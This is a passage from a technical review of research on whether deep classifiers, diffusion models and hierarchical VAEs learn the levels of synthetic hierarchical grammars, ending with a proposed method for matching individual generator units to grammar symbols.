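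Deep networks can learn from so few examples because synonyms occur equally often in the same places. In the small grammar, "a b" and "c a" each fill the left half of a quarter of X pictures and of no Y pictures. A network can learn to group them from these frequencies alone, which leaves a shorter string to classify. As a control, Cagnetta and colleagues built grammars in which every string was equally common in every type. These grammars were still hierarchical, but deep networks stayed close to chance even when trained on over 90 per cent of all the pictures. A hierarchy in the data therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it.

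They also looked inside the networks. If $a_k(x)$ holds the activations of layer *k* for picture *x*, the sensitivity to synonyms at level ℓ is

$$S_{k,\ell} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_k(x) - a_k(x')\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_k(x) - a_k(y)\rVert^2}$$

where *x*′ is the same picture with every string at that level swapped for a synonym, and *y* is an unrelated picture. A score of 0 means that the layer ignores the swap. After enough training data, the second layer and those after it ignored swaps of strokes, and each further level of the grammar took one more layer. All the layers reached this point at the same amount of data.

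This is good evidence that the layers of a classifier can follow the levels of a grammar, but it concerns whole layers, not single units. The only link to real images is a rough estimate. If the ten-category dataset CIFAR-10 had three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per symbol, a classifier would need about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which Cagnetta and colleagues consider comparable to what modern networks need. They did not measure the number of levels or synonyms, but chose values that seemed reasonable.

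### Noising a picture and restoring it

A generator has to choose between synonyms, a choice that a classifier can discard. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, calculated how a perfect diffusion model would behave on these grammars. They added noise to a picture up to some level, removed it again, and checked which symbols had changed. They used belief propagation, an exact method for tree-shaped models, to compute the probability of every hidden symbol from the known rules and the noisy strokes, and trained no diffusion network on the grammar. Because the rules were known in advance, the study doesn't show how much data a model needs to learn each level.

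In a grammar with ten levels of pairs, 32 symbols and eight synonyms, the probability of recovering the original type fell abruptly at one noise level, while the strokes and small parts changed gradually. Just above that noise level, the restored picture had a new type but kept some of the original small parts.

The abrupt fall requires a strict grammar, meaning one whose rules use only a small share *f* = $m/v^{s-1}$ of the possible strings. If *sf* is below 1, neighbouring symbols contain enough information to correct an error. If *sf* is above 1, even slight noise makes the type unrecoverable in a tall grammar. The ten-level grammar has *sf* = 2 × 8/32 = 0.5. The small grammar uses six of its nine pairs, so its *sf* is 1.33, and a taller grammar with the same proportions would not show the abrupt fall.

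For real images, Sclocchi and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They added noise to 10,000 photographs, used the model to remove it, and passed the originals and the new images through a separate classifier. The similarity between the classifier's final outputs for the two sets dropped sharply at about half of the full noising time. Similarity in its early layers fell smoothly, and after the drop it was higher than in the other layers. In one example, a dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears.

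The classifier's layers stood in for the levels of the hierarchy. That is reasonable for describing the images, but the experiment didn't examine the diffusion model's units, and the model could produce the same images without any unit that represents a paw.

A follow-up by Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, measured which strokes change together. In the small grammar, respelling P as "c a" instead of "a b" changes two neighbouring strokes, while changing the type can alter all four. The size of the blocks that change together therefore indicates how high in the tree the change began. In the theory and in simulations, the blocks were largest at the noise level where the type is lost. For photographs, the follow-up compared patches using a separate image encoder and found qualitative agreement. *The Physics of Data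 and Tasks* (2025) describes such a test, which used 344 starting images with 128 restorations of each and found the largest blocks at 60 to 70 per cent of the full noising time. This peak at an intermediate noise level is a more specific prediction than large blocks alone, which would be weak evidence because replacing any large object changes many patches at once. This work also examined only the networks' outputs.

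### How much data each level needs

In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on the grammars, using a convolutional U-Net with one resolution block for each level. They generated 1,024 samples from each model and counted how many obeyed the rules at each level.

Their prediction compares a signal with noise. To group synonyms, training has to detect a correlation between a string of symbols and a stroke elsewhere in the picture. For level ℓ the typical size of that correlation is about $1/\sqrt{v^3 m^{\ell+2}}$, and with *P* training pictures the random error in measuring it is about $1/\sqrt{v^2 m P}$. Setting the two equal gives

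$$P_\ell \approx v\, m^{\ell+1}$$

Each level therefore needs *m* times as much data as the one below. With 32 symbols and eight synonyms, the formula gives about 16,000 pictures for level 2, 131,000 for level 3 and a million for level 4. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the formula leaves out constant factors. The amount of data needed grows as a power of the picture's size, much more slowly than the number of possible pictures.

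As predicted, models trained on a moderate amount of data produced valid small parts in invalid combinations, and models trained on more data learned the higher rules too. In two-level grammars, the data needed to learn the top level grew as *m*³, also as predicted. The classifiers of Cagnetta and colleagues learned all levels together, probably because their only training signal came from the type at the top, whereas a denoising network can learn from neighbouring strokes.

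Favero and colleagues also measured synonym sensitivity inside the U-Net. With more training data, the deeper layers of the encoder became insensitive to synonyms at higher and higher levels. The network began to follow the rules at one level just as it became insensitive to synonyms one level below. In the decoder, sensitivity returned layer by layer towards the output, which Favero and colleagues interpret as the decoder expanding each symbol into its parts.

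Of these studies, this one comes closest to the claim that a generator composes, but the decoder result could also arise because the skip connections let a decoder layer recover the spelling of a part from the encoder instead of from the layer above. Repeating the measurement with the skip connections cut or replaced would help to separate the two explanations. The architecture also matched the grammar exactly. Each kernel covered *s* symbols and moved *s* positions at a time, so every part had its own cell, which is not the case in a photograph.

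For real images, Favero and colleagues trained a U-Net on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels and saved it at several stages of training. They passed 10,000 generated images per stage through a trained classifier and compared its activations with those for real photographs. The statistics of the early layers matched first and those of the deeper layers later. After 10,000 training steps, the images contained object-like shapes but lacked global consistency. This order fits the theory, but the evidence again comes from a classifier's activations on the generated images.

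The training pictures in the grammar experiments were all different, so a larger dataset was also a more varied one. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) separates size from variety for a simpler kind of composition, with four shapes and eight colours. Training on more of the 32 combinations helped the models produce unseen ones more than adding images of the same combinations did. A colour isn't a part of a shape, so this doesn't test a hierarchy, but it suggests that researchers should report the number of distinct combinations as well as images.

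### When the upper layers are unnecessary

Some generators draw new random numbers at every layer. In a hierarchical VAE, the top latent vector $z_L$ determines the distribution of the next one, and so on down to $z_1$, which determines the distribution of the image *x*. It is tempting to expect objects at the top and strokes at the bottom. Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models*, argue that training gives no reason to expect this. Their proof has three steps:

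1. If training reaches the best possible value of its objective, the model's images have the same distribution as the data, and the encoder gives the correct probabilities for the latent vectors behind any image.
2. Take a real image, draw $z_1$ from the encoder, and draw a new image from $z_1$. The new image also follows the distribution of the data.
3. Repeat this many times. If the chain can get from any image to any other (if it is "ergodic"), it eventually samples the whole distribution, without ever using $z_2$ to $z_L$.

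A second version covers models in which each layer receives input from all the layers above it. In this version, the chain draws every latent vector from the encoder and never uses the learned links between the vectors.

The proof requires the chain to be ergodic, and this condition can fail even when a model has learned the small grammar perfectly, with the parts in $z_1$ and the type in $z_2$. Starting from "a b b b", the encoder finds P Q, and the decoder can only produce another spelling of P Q, so the chain reaches only four of the 16 pictures. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a model that has found the true parts of an unambiguous grammar, because that model needs its upper layer to choose which parts go together. More generally, the proof shows only that the upper layers can be redundant. A model that starts without an image also still needs them to supply $z_1$.

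Zhao and colleagues' second argument is that in most of these models, each layer sets only the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution for the next. Type X consists of either P Q or R P, with nothing in between, and a single Gaussian can't represent that choice. The upper layer could record which pair was used, but it would then contain more than the type.

In their experiments, a three-layer VAE trained on handwritten digits produced samples of similar visual quality from the bottom layer's chain and from the full model. But when they changed the random numbers one layer at a time, almost all the variation came from the top layer. The two results are compatible if the lower layers mostly pass on information from the top layer, so that every layer contains the content instead of each representing a different level of it.

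The proof covers layers that have their own random numbers. The AND-OR generator and DCGAN compute everything from a single latent vector at the top, so the proof does not apply directly to their feature maps.

### Placing features by depth

Zhao and colleagues proposed a different design, the variational ladder autoencoder. Its latent vectors are independent Gaussians, and they enter the decoder at different depths:

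$$\tilde z_L = f_L(z_L), \qquad \tilde z_\ell = f_\ell(\tilde z_{\ell+1},\, z_\ell)$$

Here each *f* is a small network. The vector $z_L$ passes through all of them, while $z_1$ enters close to the pixels. The design assumes that more abstract features need deeper networks. On handwritten digits, the bottom vector controlled stroke width, the middle one controlled the digit's width and tilt, and the top one mostly controlled which digit it was. On CelebA faces, the vectors controlled, from bottom to top, ambient colour, skin and hair colour, identity, and pose.

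Zhao and colleagues judged these results by looking at pictures. The results show an order of control, as in StyleGAN. The latent vectors are independent by design, so only the decoder can represent that a certain whole requires certain parts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model with this design can't learn other kinds of structure.

Cui, Wu and Han (2023), in *Learning Hierarchical Features with Joint Latent Space Energy-Based Prior*, accept the criticism of stacked models. They trained a newer one with six layers, BIVA, on digits, and again the top layers controlled the main variation. They kept the ladder design but replaced its independent Gaussians with

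$$p(z) \propto \exp\big(F(z_1, \dots, z_L)\big)\, p_0(z)$$

where $p_0$ is the old Gaussian distribution and *F* is a small trained network that makes some combinations of latent vectors more likely than others. To compare the two designs, they trained classifiers to predict an image's label from the latent vector at each layer:

| Dataset | Design | Layer 1 (bottom) | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
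|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ladder | 35.7% | 57.9% | 52.1% | – |
| Handwritten digits | Energy-based | 32.6% | 58.3% | 67.6% | – |
| Fashion items | Ladder | 52.4% | 35.7% | 83.2% | – |
| Fashion items | Energy-based | 39.3% | 44.8% | 84.3% | – |
| House numbers | Ladder | 22.6% | 27.0% | 56.7% | 52.1% |
| House numbers | Energy-based | 21.0% | 25.3% | 30.6% | 86.6% |

Accuracy rises at every step on all three datasets with the energy-based design, but on none of them with the ladder. The label is a single high-level property, so the table shows that it moved to the top but not what the lower layers hold. Cui and colleagues also used artificial images of 3D shapes whose factors are known. Their model scored 0.554 on a measure of whether each factor has its own latent number, compared with 0.357 for the best version of a ladder trained in stages. But shape, size and colour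 are separate attributes, and none is built from the others. Training the same models on a grammar would be a more direct test, because a Gaussian layer can't represent the two options of type X.

### Scoring a generator's units against the grammar

None of these studies matched the single units of a generator to the symbols of a grammar. (The artificial activations that Korznikov and colleagues used to test sparse autoencoders had known patterns, but no levels.) The test is practical with a small GAN or with the AND-OR generator:

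1. Choose a strict grammar with at least three levels. With 32 symbols and eight synonyms, a row of eight random strokes forms four valid pairs only 0.4 per cent of the time.
2. Draw each stroke as a tile, and shift each whole picture by a random few pixels. If every part fills exactly one cell of a grid, the architecture supplies the right division.
3. Leave some combinations out of the training data.
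4. Train the generator, read its images back into strokes, and count how many obey the rules at each level and how many contain combinations it never saw. If it fails at a level, there is no point in looking for units there.
5. Work out the true symbols at every position of each generated image. The grammar has only one reading, so a program can do this exactly for valid images, without a segmenter.
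6. Compare each unit with every symbol at every level.

The last step has to distinguish a part from one of its spellings and from the whole that contains it. These are the IoU scores of four possible units for the left half of the picture, over the 16 pictures of the small grammar:

| The unit is active when | IoU with spelling "a b" | IoU with part P | IoU with type X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left half is "a b" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
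| The left half is P, in either spelling | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The picture is of type X | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| The left half begins with "a" | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

On this data, a unit for one spelling of P and a unit for the whole picture both reach an IoU of 0.5 with P, a score that would count as an excellent match in a photograph. The synonym test tells them apart, because a unit that detects P stays equally active when the spelling changes but the part doesn't. In a GAN, the researcher can't feed in a respelled picture, but can compare generated images that differ only in spelling.

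Two scores are worth reporting: the share of the grammar's parts that have a matching unit, and the share of active units that match anything, with each unit allowed only one match. These scores can miss a part that the generator spreads over several units, so a regression on the whole layer should accompany them. A second generator, trained on pictures that combine the same parts at random, serves the same purpose as the earlier block exchange. It should have units for the parts but none for the types.

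The grammar also predicts the effect of an intervention. Replacing a unit for type X with its counterpart for type Y should turn P Q or R P into Q P or R R. If the result is often P R, which neither type contains, the unit affects the parts separately rather than selecting a whole. If the results are valid pairs, the researcher can then hold the part units fixed, this time with a true list of the parts.
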